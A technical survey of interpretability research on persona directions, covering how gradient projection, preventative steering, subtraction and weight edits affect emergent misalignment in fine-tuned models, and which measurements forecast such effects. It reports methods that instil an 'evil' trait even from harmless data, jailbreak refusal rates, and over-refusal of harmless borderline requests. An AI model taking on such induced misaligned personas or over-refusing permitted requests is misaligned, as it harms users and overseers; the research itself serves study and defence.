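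Other checks support a real effect on training. The persona subspace overlaps with the model's default assistant direction (cosine 0.565), so the projection could have worked by disrupting assistant behavior in general. But misalignment was still 0.0% after Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to that direction. When the training data was extreme-sports advice, the projection lowered misalignment from 25.9% to 0.0%, and a second epoch raised it only to 0.02%. In contrast, Nadaf reports that a penalty Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested on misalignment features stopped working by the second epoch.

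### Constraining the directions that finished updates use

Training hardly writes along the persona subspace, so Nadaf also constrained directions along which it does write. To find them, Nadaf collected the main output directions of the three misaligned models' finished updates to the writer matrices in the middle half of the network, and kept the eight that the models shared most. In a new fine-tune, this "write core" held 17.1% of the squared length of the LoRA output factors, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. When Nadaf removed the core from the gradient at every step, its share fell to 0.08%, so Adam didn't undo the constraint.

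The constraint lowered the misalignment margin (the preference for misaligned over aligned answers) by 0.541 nats. Constraining a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 0.149 nats, so part of the effect comes from restricting the weights at all. Nadaf reports a one-sided p-value of 0.033 when treating the 195 test items as independent, and 0.052 when grouping items that share a prompt.

The reduction is also very small. The original model's margin on the 195 items averaged −79.4 nats, and after unconstrained fine-tuning it averaged −34.6. If these measurements are comparable, fine-tuning raised the margin by about 45 nats and the constraint prevented about 1% of the rise. The share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. That drop is within the sampling error, which is about 2 percentage points for 700 answers per model even if the answers are independent.

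The constraint had a much larger effect on a second margin, which measures how readily the model writes villain dialogue, explains malware or criticizes insecure code on request instead of refusing. That margin fell from 9.31 to 3.50 nats, while the random constraint left it at 9.56. So the write core does affect the model's behavior, but its main role may be in producing text by or about bad characters, rather than in broad misalignment specifically. Nadaf tested only complete removal, with one training run per condition. A weaker constraint might have reduced misalignment without lowering the second margin, or it might have reduced both.

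Nadaf interprets the persona subspace and the write core as two sides of one structure but did not measure their overlap. In the evidence so far, they respond differently. Blocking the persona subspace in the gradient had no measurable effect, while blocking the write core had a small effect.

### Removing the gradient component and forcing its sign

Grant and colleagues also removed a persona direction from the training signal, but from the activation gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers for one epoch and changed the gradient at the output of all 28 layers, at every token. Let g be the negative activation gradient, v the evil vector scaled to length 1, and s = g·v. They compared three changes:

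- Removing the component replaces g with g − sv.
- Forcing it toward evil replaces g with g − sv + |s|v.
- Forcing it away from evil replaces g with g − sv − |s|v.

The forward pass stayed unchanged in each case. The table gives the evil score, with the coherence score in parentheses, both out of 100.

| Training texts and direction | Ordinary gradient | Component removed | Forced toward | Forced away |
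|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil texts, evil vector | 90.0 (89.4) | 89.6 (89.5) | 96.1 (31.0) | 0.5 (81.8) |
| Evil texts, random vector | 90.0 (89.4) | 90.2 (89.1) | 91.8 (88.8) | 91.5 (88.3) |

Grant and colleagues removed the component from the gradient of the activations, which barely changed the result, as with Nadaf's gradient filter. An intervention's effect may therefore depend on whether it changes the forward pass, rather than on whether it acts on activations or weights, which is how Nadaf describes the contrast between the two projections. Removing a component from either gradient blocks direct writes along the direction, but the model can still use that direction and reach it through other layers. The two studies differ in model size, behavior and number of directions, so this explanation needs a test within one setup.

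Forcing the sign had a large effect because it stops positive and negative projections from cancelling. Suppose the projections s at four tokens are 3, −2, 1 and −2. They sum to zero, so ordinary training has no net push along v, and removing the component leaves the net push at zero. Forcing every sign to be positive creates a net push of 8, and forcing them all to be negative creates one of −8. In actual training on the evil texts without forced signs, the projections partly cancel, leaving a slightly positive net push.

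Training on harmless texts normally leaves the evil score at 0, but forcing the component toward evil during that training raised the score to 97.7. The experiments show that a consistent push along the evil vector during training can create or prevent the trait. However, the result of removing the component suggests that ordinary training doesn't rely on such a push.

An ordinary push also fades as the model learns, whereas a forced push continues. When Grant and colleagues forced the component away from evil for three epochs, the average projection of the activations on the vector went from −22.8 to −859.8, compared with a change of about 6 units in ordinary training, and the model produced only nonsense. After one epoch of forcing away from evil, the model was still mostly coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain the low evil score in the table. Forcing toward evil damaged coherence much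 more, even in one epoch.

### Adding the vector during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced, adds the persona vector to the activations during training and omits it afterwards. Grant and colleagues added the evil vector after layer 20 while training on evil texts for three epochs. The final evil score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. With a random vector of the same length, the score was 98% of the score without steering, and with the sycophancy vector scaled to that length, it was 95%.

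A simple model explains why adding "evil" can make a model less evil. Suppose the training texts are most probable when the stream is displaced by c times the vector. If steering supplies ε of this displacement, the weights have to supply only

u = c − ε

and u is all that remains once steering stops. If ε is larger than c, the weights learn to push the other way.

The loss on the evil texts was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75, so c is about 0.75. The simple model then predicts a shift of +0.75 vector lengths from ordinary training and −1.25 from training with steering at strength 2. The measured shifts along the evil vector were +5.7 and −7.0 units. Both signs match the prediction, and the ratio of the second shift to the first is −1.2, reasonably close to the predicted −1.7.

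The same formula predicts that the final shift doesn't depend on the starting point, so preventative steering should also work on a model that is already evil. Grant and colleagues continued training such a model on the evil texts, and its evil score ended 61 points lower with steering at strength 2 than without steering. The difference was 58 points when they started from the original model.

They also repeated their test of single weight steps on 100 evil texts, this time with the evil vector present during each step. For every text, the resulting activation change at layers 20 and 24, measured without steering, pointed further away from the evil vector than in the original test.

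The component along the vector doesn't determine how evil the model is. At steering strength 2, the trained model's average activation was farther from evil along the vector than the original model's, yet its evil score was 33.3, compared with about 0 for the original. Much of the trait must come from changes that this component doesn't capture. The figures in Grant and colleagues also imply that at most 7.8% of the squared change that steering makes to the activation gradient lies along the evil vector.

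Removing the gradient component along the vector weakens the protection from preventative steering but doesn't eliminate it. In one-epoch runs, preventative steering reduced the evil score from 90.0 to 23.6. With the component removed, the score was 43.2, so about 30% of the protection was lost. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to be evil to the training prompts and omits it after training, didn't depend on this component. It gave a score of 1.2 with the ordinary gradient and 1.1 with the component removed.

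Preventative steering can also block harmless learning. When the evil training texts were in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals, and a model steered at strength 2 wrote 50.8%. Strengths of 3 and above protected almost completely against evil, but they also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. Steering protected only weakly against hallucination, lowering the score from 99.3 to 86.0.

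### Subtracting the vector during training

Drake and Eberstadt steered in the opposite direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which is overtly harmful. Removing the persona direction from the activations of such a model after training had roughly halved its misalignment, from 21.4% to 9.8%. Subtracting the direction during training increased misalignment:

| Model | Ordinary training | Random vector | Persona direction subtracted |
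|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 15.5–19.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 12.0% | 28.4% |

The single figures are averages over three training runs, and the increase appeared in every run at both sizes. The random vectors lowered misalignment on average, so the increase isn't a general effect of disturbing the activations.

This result follows from the formula for preventative steering. Subtracting s times the vector means setting ε = −s, so training makes the weights supply c + s. When the subtraction stops, the model has more of the persona than ordinary training would have given it. Drake and Eberstadt likewise describe the effect as the mirror image of preventative steering, with the optimizer compensating for what the intervention removes.

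A projection doesn't invite the same compensation. If v has length 1 and the weights add uv to the stream, then

(I − vvᵀ)(h + uv) = (I − vvᵀ)h

Projection removes the displacement u, so increasing u can't reduce the loss. Subtraction changes the stream to h + (u − s)v, so training can cancel the intervention by raising u. This difference may explain why projection in Nadaf's experiment and subtraction in this one had opposite effects, even though both might appear to take away the persona direction.

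Drake and Eberstadt also propose that the effect depends on the training data. In their account, the persona is only a shortcut for a low-rank adapter trained on insecure code, and training reaches another solution if the shortcut is removed. For bad medical advice, the persona is part of a solution spread over many directions in the weights, so the optimizer counteracts a push against it. In support, they found that misalignment returned gradually as they kept more singular directions of the medical update. For LoRA on insecure code, inoculation prompting lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 0%, and fine-tuning perpendicular to the persona direction also reduced it.

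But the data alone can't explain the difference, because the activation projection completely prevented misalignment in Nadaf's experiment, where the financial and sports advice was also openly harmful. That experiment used LoRA on a 14-billion-parameter model and several directions per layer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the operation either. Subtracting the persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code could distinguish the two explanations. The compensation formula predicts more misalignment if fitting the code requires some of the persona, while the shortcut account predicts less.

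Drake and Eberstadt tried steering toward the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code. In the 32B model, 0.50% of answers were misaligned, the same as without steering, and a random vector gave 0.58%. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction during full fine-tuning isn't enough to create broad misalignment. But preventative steering also adds a persona vector during training, and it does so to suppress a trait. The formula predicts that misalignment will decrease once the vector is removed, and a rate of 0.50% can hardly fall any further. To create misalignment, the training signal itself would have to push the weights toward the persona, as it did when Grant and colleagues forced the sign of the gradient on harmless texts.

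## Editing a finished model through activations or through weights

An edit along a persona direction should act more predictably after training, when no optimizer can compensate for it, and edits to activations do. Nadaf extracted the main persona direction of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning and added it to the same model at three layers while the model generated answers. At strengths of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the residual stream's typical length, the shares of misaligned answers were 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same length gave 0% at all five strengths. The 45.4% is well above the 27.7% that fine-tuning on risky financial advice produced, but the vector at that strength is very large. At a strength of 50%, fewer than 5% of the answers were still coherent.

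A permanent change to the weights would be more convenient than editing activations, because the edited model runs like any other. Evidence is mixed on whether an activation direction also makes a good weight edit, and much depends on how one copies the direction into the weights.

### From a steering vector to weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert steering vectors into weight edits without gradient training. They compute a mean-difference vector for each layer's attention output and another for its MLP output. They then edit the writer matrices piece by piece. A piece is either one attention head's part of the attention output matrix or one hidden unit's column of the down-projection. Each piece W receives a change ΔW = λukᵀ, which they choose in three steps. Let v be the steering vector for the attention or MLP output that the piece contributes to, scaled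 to length 1.

1. The change should move the piece's output only along v, whatever the input. This forces u = v.
2. For an input a, the piece already writes the amount v·Wa along v. The change should be large for the inputs where this amount is large. Setting k to Wᵀv, scaled to length 1, makes the two perfectly correlated.
3. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the piece's average output. The formula is λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)), where ρ and α control how many pieces change and by how much.

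For example, with ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a head with g = 0.20 gets λ = 1, a head with g = −0.18 gets λ = −0.5, and a head with g = 0.10 is unchanged.

If we substitute u and k into the formula for ΔW, the edited piece becomes

W′ = (I + c vvᵀ)W, with c = λ/‖Wᵀv‖

The edit therefore multiplies the component's output along v by 1 + c. Setting c = −1 removes that direction exactly, as described earlier. With c = 0.5, a head that used to write 2 units along v on one input and −1 on another now writes 3 and −1.5. A steering vector would have added the same amount on both inputs.

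The average effect still resembles steering. A head that writes 2 units along v on average has a positive c, and one that writes −2 has a negative c. If these values are 0.5 and −0.5, the averages become 3 and −1, so both move one unit in the direction of v. Every piece that the method changes moves in this direction on average, because λ always has the sign of the average amount.

### How the edits compare with steering

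Sun and colleagues tested the method on three behaviors, with two models for each:

- For safety, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct and measured how often the models refused harmful requests disguised by two automated jailbreak attacks.
- For truthfulness, they used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often the models gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one.
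- For reasoning length, they used Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B and counted the tokens the models generated before answering.

The edits were compared with three forms of steering. Representation engineering adds a vector to the attention and MLP outputs of every layer. Contrastive activation addition adds one vector to the residual stream at a layer a third of the way up the model, and ODESteer adapts the shift to the activation at that layer. At matched performance on unrelated tasks, the edits beat the best of these methods by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length.

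The safety results are the most convincing. In the table, utility is the average accuracy on grade-school math, programming and commonsense questions. The two larger comparisons come from follow-up experiments, one of which used a model that also processes images.

| Model | Method | Jailbreak prompts refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Steering selected heads | 70.5% | 27.2% |
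| Llama-2-7B | Steering selected units | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

The last two rows have equal utility but differ by almost 13 points in safety. Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 66.4% of a set of borderline but harmless requests after the edit, compared with 60.1% before, so the edit doesn't simply make the model refuse everything. Steering that raised this rate to 65.8% brought the refusal of jailbreak prompts to only 60.5%. But the edits also lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math from 48.3% to 26.9%.

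The edit raised Llama-3-8B's truthfulness score from 40.3% to 53.1% and lowered its utility by 3 points, but the higher score may not mean that the model became more truthful. When Sun and colleagues spread the changes over all pieces instead, the same model scored zero on all three utility tests but 58% on truthfulness. The original model preferred the false answer more often than not, so anything that weakens this preference can raise the score.

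The edit shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning on competition math problems from 6,675 tokens to about 4,000, but probably lowered the model's accuracy on hard questions. The edited model answered 44.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, whereas a variant of the edit that left the reasoning about 50% longer answered 67.5%.

### Is it the weights that help?

These comparisons change several things at once. The edits act on selected pieces, their size depends on the input, and they have three adjustable settings. Sun and colleagues started from 125 combinations of these settings, refined the search for each model and behavior, and picked the best by measuring the behavior on held-out data. Two of the three main steering methods instead apply the same vector everywhere, at a strength the experimenter varies.

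Steering only selected components closes part of the gap. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) steers single dimensions of an activation instead of the whole vector. Sun and colleagues implemented this by multiplying the chosen units' activations by a constant, which gave the 77.2% for selected units in the table. They acknowledge that each method picks its own components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing weights. Multiplying a unit by a constant at every token is also the same as multiplying the corresponding row or column of a weight matrix by that constant, so this kind of steering is itself a weight edit.

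One of their ablations tests more cleanly whether the shift's dependence on the input matters. It keeps the selected pieces and the strengths λ, but sets k to the piece's average input, so that the shift varies less with the input. Across the six models, average utility fell from 54% to 41%, while the scores for the target behaviors fell only slightly. This suggests that the dependence on the input protects the model's other abilities. But with k along the average input, a negative λ also moves a piece's average output away from v, when the original edit would have moved it toward v. Some of the lost utility may therefore come from pieces that now shift the output in opposite directions.

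The method's best edits for safety and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while its best edits for reasoning length changed many MLP units across many layers. This may be why the two single-layer steering methods barely shortened the reasoning.

### The same objective in three forms

A fairer comparison would train a weight edit and a steering vector on the same data with the same loss. Xu and colleagues did this. They write every intervention on a matrix W with bias b as

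(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Local weight tuning changes W and b, LoRA only W, and steering only b, in each case scaled by a single strength m.

They measure how an intervention changes preference and utility. Each prompt has one answer that shows the target concept and a matched answer that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then preference is log(P₊/P₋). Utility is log(U/(1 − U)), the log-odds of the sum U = P₊ + P₋. Suppose an intervention changes P₊ from 0.10 to 0.15 and P₋ from 0.30 to 0.01. Preference rises from −1.1 to 2.7, but utility falls from −0.4 to −1.7 because the sum falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

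This definition of utility is rather strict because any answer other than the two prepared ones counts as a failure. A fluent restaurant review in different words scores no better than gibberish.

For all three forms, preference rises about linearly at small strengths and then levels off. Utility is highest near zero strength and declines in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that normal activations lie near a curved surface, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the farther an intervention pushes it from that surface. In their model, m is the strength, and a factor D(m) falls from 1 toward 0 as the activation moves away from the surface. Preference follows (αm + β)D(m) + d, and utility follows the same formula without the αm term, with its own constants. The average R² over the three data sets, where 1 is a perfect fit, was between 0.94 and 0.99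 for preference and between 0.98 and 0.99 for utility.

The fit itself may not mean much, because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, six of them in D(m), and the data are smooth. Some similarity between the three forms is also to be expected, because for any one input, increasing m moves the matrix's output along a straight line in all three cases. The forms differ in whether that line has the same direction for every input.

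Scores of the generated text are more informative. Xu and colleagues trained each form on ten harmless concepts from the AxBench benchmark, applying the weight edits to the MLP down-projection and the vectors to the residual stream. Each cell below gives the concept score, then the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction-following and fluency scores. Both range from 0 to 2. RePS is an existing preference-based objective. SPLIT, their own objective, trains on both answers and adds a penalty when the preference for the target answer is below a set margin.

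| Model | Method | Local weights | LoRA | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary fine-tuning loss | 1.66 / 1.45 | 1.76 / 1.52 | 1.70 / 1.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RePS | 1.78 / 1.64 | 1.74 / 1.65 | 1.70 / 1.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SPLIT | 1.85 / 1.62 | 1.78 / 1.64 | 1.85 / 1.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mean difference | – | – | 1.16 / 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning loss | 1.54 / 1.13 | 1.49 / 1.32 | 1.58 / 1.58 |
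| Qwen2.5-7B | RePS | 1.69 / 1.42 | 1.49 / 1.40 | 1.74 / 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SPLIT | 1.70 / 1.43 | 1.74 / 1.64 | 1.81 / 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean difference | – | – | 0.95 / 1.00 |

Without any intervention, both scores are between 0.45 and 0.50 for both models. There are only 80 test prompts, so differences of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. In Gemma, the three forms are about equally good. In Qwen, the vector matches or beats the weight edits under every objective. The trade-off is clearest under the ordinary loss, where the local weight edit and the vector express the concept almost equally well (1.54 and 1.58), but the weight edit does much more damage to the rest of the answer.

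How the vector is obtained matters far more than whether the edit is made to weights or activations. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, mean-difference vectors reached only 53% and 55% accuracy, compared with 88–99% for trained vectors and 50% for the unmodified models. Steer2Edit's advantage may therefore not hold against steering with trained vectors, since none of the steering methods in that comparison uses a vector trained on the model's own loss.

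When Kunda and colleagues changed answer styles, another harmless case, LoRA weight edits clearly beat steering vectors. But the vectors were averages derived from the LoRA adapters, and training them directly might have narrowed the gap. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues also adjust the intensity of a style through weights, using parameter differences between models trained on contrasting styles.

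### Weight edits that leave the behavior in place

Nadaf tried to reduce misalignment by copying activation directions into the writer matrices, and three such edits failed. All three use the projection (I − QQᵀ) from the previous section to remove directions. Nadaf judged them only by log-probability margins and generated no answers with the edited models.

In one edit, Nadaf tried to reduce misalignment without reducing the model's ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf extracted a direction for each, removed the portrayal direction from the misalignment direction, and projected the remainder out of the writer matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original model. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats and the portrayal margin by 0.46. A selective edit should have lowered the misalignment margin more, but the difference between the two drops is within the error. Both drops are tiny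 compared with the original model's average preference of 79 nats for the aligned answers.

Another edit subtracted the persona component from the finished updates of the three misaligned models. It did not clearly reduce misalignment more than it reduced the trained behavior in any of the three, and in two it reduced the trained behavior more. The component is only 0.3% of the update, so there was little to subtract.

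The remaining edit projected the persona subspace out of six writer matrices of the original model, two at each of the three layers. The edited model was no harder than the original to push toward misalignment when Nadaf added the persona direction to the residual stream at increasing strength. In both models, 0.15 was the lowest strength tested that raised the margin by more than 4 nats. The margin rose 1.21 times as fast in the edited model (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37), and a random direction had almost no effect. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model's activations, about 97% of their squared length lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

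Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and therefore 96 writer matrices, and the 90 that were not edited could still write into the subspace. No training took place after the edit, so the 97% doesn't mean that the edited weights recovered. The edit could also hardly pass the test with the added vector, because it changes only what six matrices write. The vector goes directly into the stream, where no edited matrix can remove it, and the later layers read it as before. The result shows that the model still responds to the persona direction, but not whether the edit reduced the model's own use of it.

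A prompt that presents bad behavior as the expected behavior also raised the edited model's margin, without any added vector. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether this rise passed the 4-nat threshold.

### Removing the subspace at run time

Removing the subspace from the activations of an already fine-tuned model while it generated answers worked better, eliminating 36.0% of the misalignment (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%). Removing a random subspace changed the rate by less than 2%. Applying the same projection during training had prevented misalignment completely. Once the model has learned to be misaligned, much of the behavior evidently survives without this subspace at those three layers, either because other computations also produce it or because later layers restore the subspace.

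The experiments aren't matched, so they don't show that activation edits work and weight edits don't. The 36% comes from judging a fine-tuned model's answers. Two of the weight edits were applied to the original model, which had no misalignment to remove, and all three were measured by margins. Generating answers with the fine-tuned models after the subtraction would give a direct comparison.

The run-time projection removes everything that earlier matrices wrote into the subspace, while an edit to six matrices leaves the other matrices' contributions in place. If each of the 96 writer matrices contributed one unit along a direction, projecting the direction out of six of them would leave 90 units. Multiplying the contributions of those six by 17 would double the total. Strengthening a direction through a few matrices is therefore easier than removing it, because a projection can only reduce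 a matrix's contribution to zero. Steer2Edit changes components throughout the network and can amplify or reverse their contributions, which may be why it succeeded with essentially the same kind of edit.

### What the failed edits leave open

Nadaf's results come from one model and one way of translating an activation direction u into weights, which is to use u on the output side of a writer matrix. This translation is right when it gives the weight change with the greatest effect on the readout r = u·h, the component along u of the stream h at some layer. If a writer matrix W in that layer adds Wa directly to h, the gradient of r with respect to W is uaᵀ, so writing along u is correct. If the matrix is in an earlier layer, the layers in between transform what it writes. The gradient is then (Jᵀu)aᵀ, where J is the derivative of h with respect to the earlier stream, and Jᵀu may point in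 a quite different direction from u.

Nadaf has not tried an edit along this gradient, although computing it takes only one backward pass per test item. Another candidate is the write core, the eight directions that the misaligned models' updates share most, but nobody has edited it in a finished model. Its overlap with the persona subspace is unknown, so editing one might not change the other.

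## Which measurement forecasts the effect of an edit

Nadaf's persona direction steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct strongly, but projecting it out of six writer matrices left the model just as easy to push toward misalignment. A measurement that forecasts the effect of steering may therefore fail for a weight edit, and may also fail for fine-tuning. Some of the best-known correlations also come from measurements that researchers can make only after training, too late to forecast its effect.

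### How well a vector will steer

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether a vector steers better when there is a larger gap between the average activations with and without the behavior. Across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie, the size of the gap had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score of the steered answers. The 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

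Bas and Novak use the trait score after steering as their outcome, not the increase that steering caused. If a model is already agreeable, a vector that does nothing still gets a high score for agreeableness. They also describe the predictor as a gap in activations in one passage and as a gap in trait scores in another.

Consistency across examples seems to predict an edit's effect better. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 data sets of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question, Braun subtracted Llama-2-7B-Chat's activation on one answer from its activation on the other, then averaged 250 of these differences to get a steering vector. The more closely the differences agreed with their average, the more the vector raised the preference for the intended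 answer on new questions, and the less often it lowered that preference. Overall, steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and between 3% and 50% in individual data sets.

Braun's other successful predictor is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the activations along the steering vector. If the gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the result is 5 and the two groups of activations hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 20 instead, the result is 0.5 and they mostly overlap. The gap alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which may explain part of the disagreement with Bas and Novak, although the two studies also used different models and outcomes.

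Some of Braun's result may come from the length of the vectors. Suppose all the differences Δ have the same length L, and let s be their average. The mean cosine between the differences and s is then

E[Δ·s] / (L‖s‖) = ‖s‖² / (L‖s‖) = ‖s‖ / L

so low agreement automatically makes the steering vector short. In the most steerable data sets, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to less than 0.25. Braun added each vector at its original length, so the data sets with low agreement also got a weaker push. The share of answers that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because to first order, shortening a vector doesn't change the sign of its effect.

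Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven ways, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 with each other, but they mostly succeeded and failed on the same data sets, with correlations often above 0.8. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behavior than on the exact vector, and a trial with one vector is a good guide to how well another will work.

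### From a small dose to a large one

One could also try a vector at low strength to forecast its effect at full strength. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, report numbers that allow such a check, although they were studying a different question. They gave a model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then added a vector at one layer, built from the outputs of selected attention heads on correctly paired examples. For reference, they copied the final token's activations from the prompt with correctly paired examples into that layer and every later one. The vector produced 54% of the reference effect in a Qwen model putting words into the past tense, and 82% in a Llama model translating English into Spanish.

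These vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the length of that difference, the effects fell to 0.7% in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama. If effects were proportional to length, the full-length vectors would have effects of 54% and 44%. This forecast is almost exact for Qwen but only about half the true effect for Llama.

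A successful trial doesn't show that the chosen direction is special. In Qwen, three comparison vectors of the same length had effects of 61–67%, at least as large as the intended vector's. Two were differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts from the same task, and the third came from a different task. A random vector reached 18%. In Llama, no comparison vector exceeded 9%.

Luo and colleagues found that a vector's cosine with the original sycophancy vector forecast the vector's effect well. They scaled their vectors so that each disturbed the model's output by the same amount, whereas Shih and colleagues matched only the lengths. This difference may matter because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

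### Which other behaviors steering will change

A steering vector can have its intended effect and also change other behaviors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B with mean-difference vectors for about 50 behaviors, and had a judge model score every answer for 67 behaviors. On average, a vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviors, while random vectors had almost no effect.

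The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of five variants explained 23%. In these models, a low cosine between a new vector and the refusal direction was no evidence that steering with that vector would leave refusals unchanged, though this comparison is a common safety check.

One reason is that the cosine between two directions is the same whichever comes first, while side effects often depend on which behavior is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign.

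The gradients of the behavior scores can explain why steering toward behavior A may affect behavior B differently than steering toward B affects A. To first order, steering with the vector v_A for behavior A changes the score for B by g_B·v_A, where g_B is the gradient of that score. Steering with v_B changes the score for A by g_A·v_B. For example, if v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), g_A = (1, −0.5) and g_B = (0.5, 1), each vector raises its own behavior's score by 1, but v_A raises the score for B by 0.5 while v_B lowers the score for A by 0.5. The cosine between the two vectors is zero. Unlike the gradients, it doesn't take into account how later layers transform a vector.

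Ong and colleagues use ordinary text, without steering, to estimate how later layers transform a steering vector. They learn a map from activations at the steered layer to activations four or five layers later, pass the steering vector through it, and apply a linear probe for the behavior that might change as a side effect. The method predicted the correct sign for 68–78% of the side effects it flagged.

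A single axis from terse to elaborate answers accounts for about 64% of the variance in side effects. This may explain part of this success, since knowing whether a vector makes answers more elaborate may be enough to predict the sign of many side effects. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behavior the judge scored, so some behaviors change easily whichever vector is used.

Successful steering also doesn't forecast what removing the same vector will do. Drake and Eberstadt added the persona vector built without misaligned fine-tunes to the unmodified 32B instruction-tuned model, and 11.5% of the answers became misaligned. The persona direction from their insecure-code models, added at the same length, produced no misaligned answers in 800, although the two directions partly agree. But removing the first vector from the model trained on bad medical advice didn't reduce that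 model's misalignment. Its misalignment rate was 27.3% after this removal, compared with 10.1% after removing the direction taken from its own answers.

### Forecasting fine-tuning from activations

Chen and colleagues found that the shift of a fine-tuned model's activations along a persona vector correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait, with r between 0.76 and 0.97. The vectors for other traits gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the relationship isn't specific to the trait. The shift can't forecast the effect of fine-tuning, because measuring it requires training the model first.

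Their actual forecast is the projection difference, which requires only the original model and the training data. For each prompt x, let y be the answer in the data and y′ the answer the model gives on its own. With h as the average activation over an answer and v as the persona vector scaled to length 1, the measure is the average of

[h(x, y) − h(x, y′)]·v

over the data set. Suppose the training answers have an average projection of 3. If the model's own answers have one of 2.8, the difference is 0.2 and the data have little to teach about the trait. If the model's own answers have one of −1, the difference is 4. Chen and colleagues report that the projection difference correlates strongly with trait scores after fine-tuning.

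### Forecasting fine-tuning by trial steering

Blank and colleagues tested whether steering can forecast subliminal learning. For each of 16 animals, they measured how often the teacher vector made Qwen2.5-7B name that animal as its favorite, and how often a student did so after training on the teacher's numbers. The two rates had a rank correlation of 0.752, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Steering never made the model name four of the animals, and the students learned none of those four. OLMo and Llama models showed the same pattern.

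After two epochs, the peacock seemed to be an exception, because steering often made the model name it but the student hadn't acquired the preference. After ten epochs, the student named the peacock about as often as the steered model did. Trial steering correctly forecast what the student could learn, but not how many epochs it would need.

The test favors the method because Blank and colleagues knew which trait to look for. A developer with an unfamiliar data set would have to try many vectors. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a related approach that avoids this problem by averaging the model's representations of the candidate data and injecting the average into the forward pass.

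One can also steer the model and measure its loss on the training data instead of judging its answers, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed with their toxic-persona direction. Steered loss identified harmful data sets with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 for single prompts and 0.91 after averaging, where 1 is perfect. Recognizing harmful data is a different task from forecasting how misaligned a model will become, because some harmful data sets cause much more misalignment than others.

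Drake and Eberstadt's loss slopes come closer to measuring that difference. They took the size of the slope along the persona direction in four fully fine-tuned 32B models:

| Training data | Rated openness of harm | Loss slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
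| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

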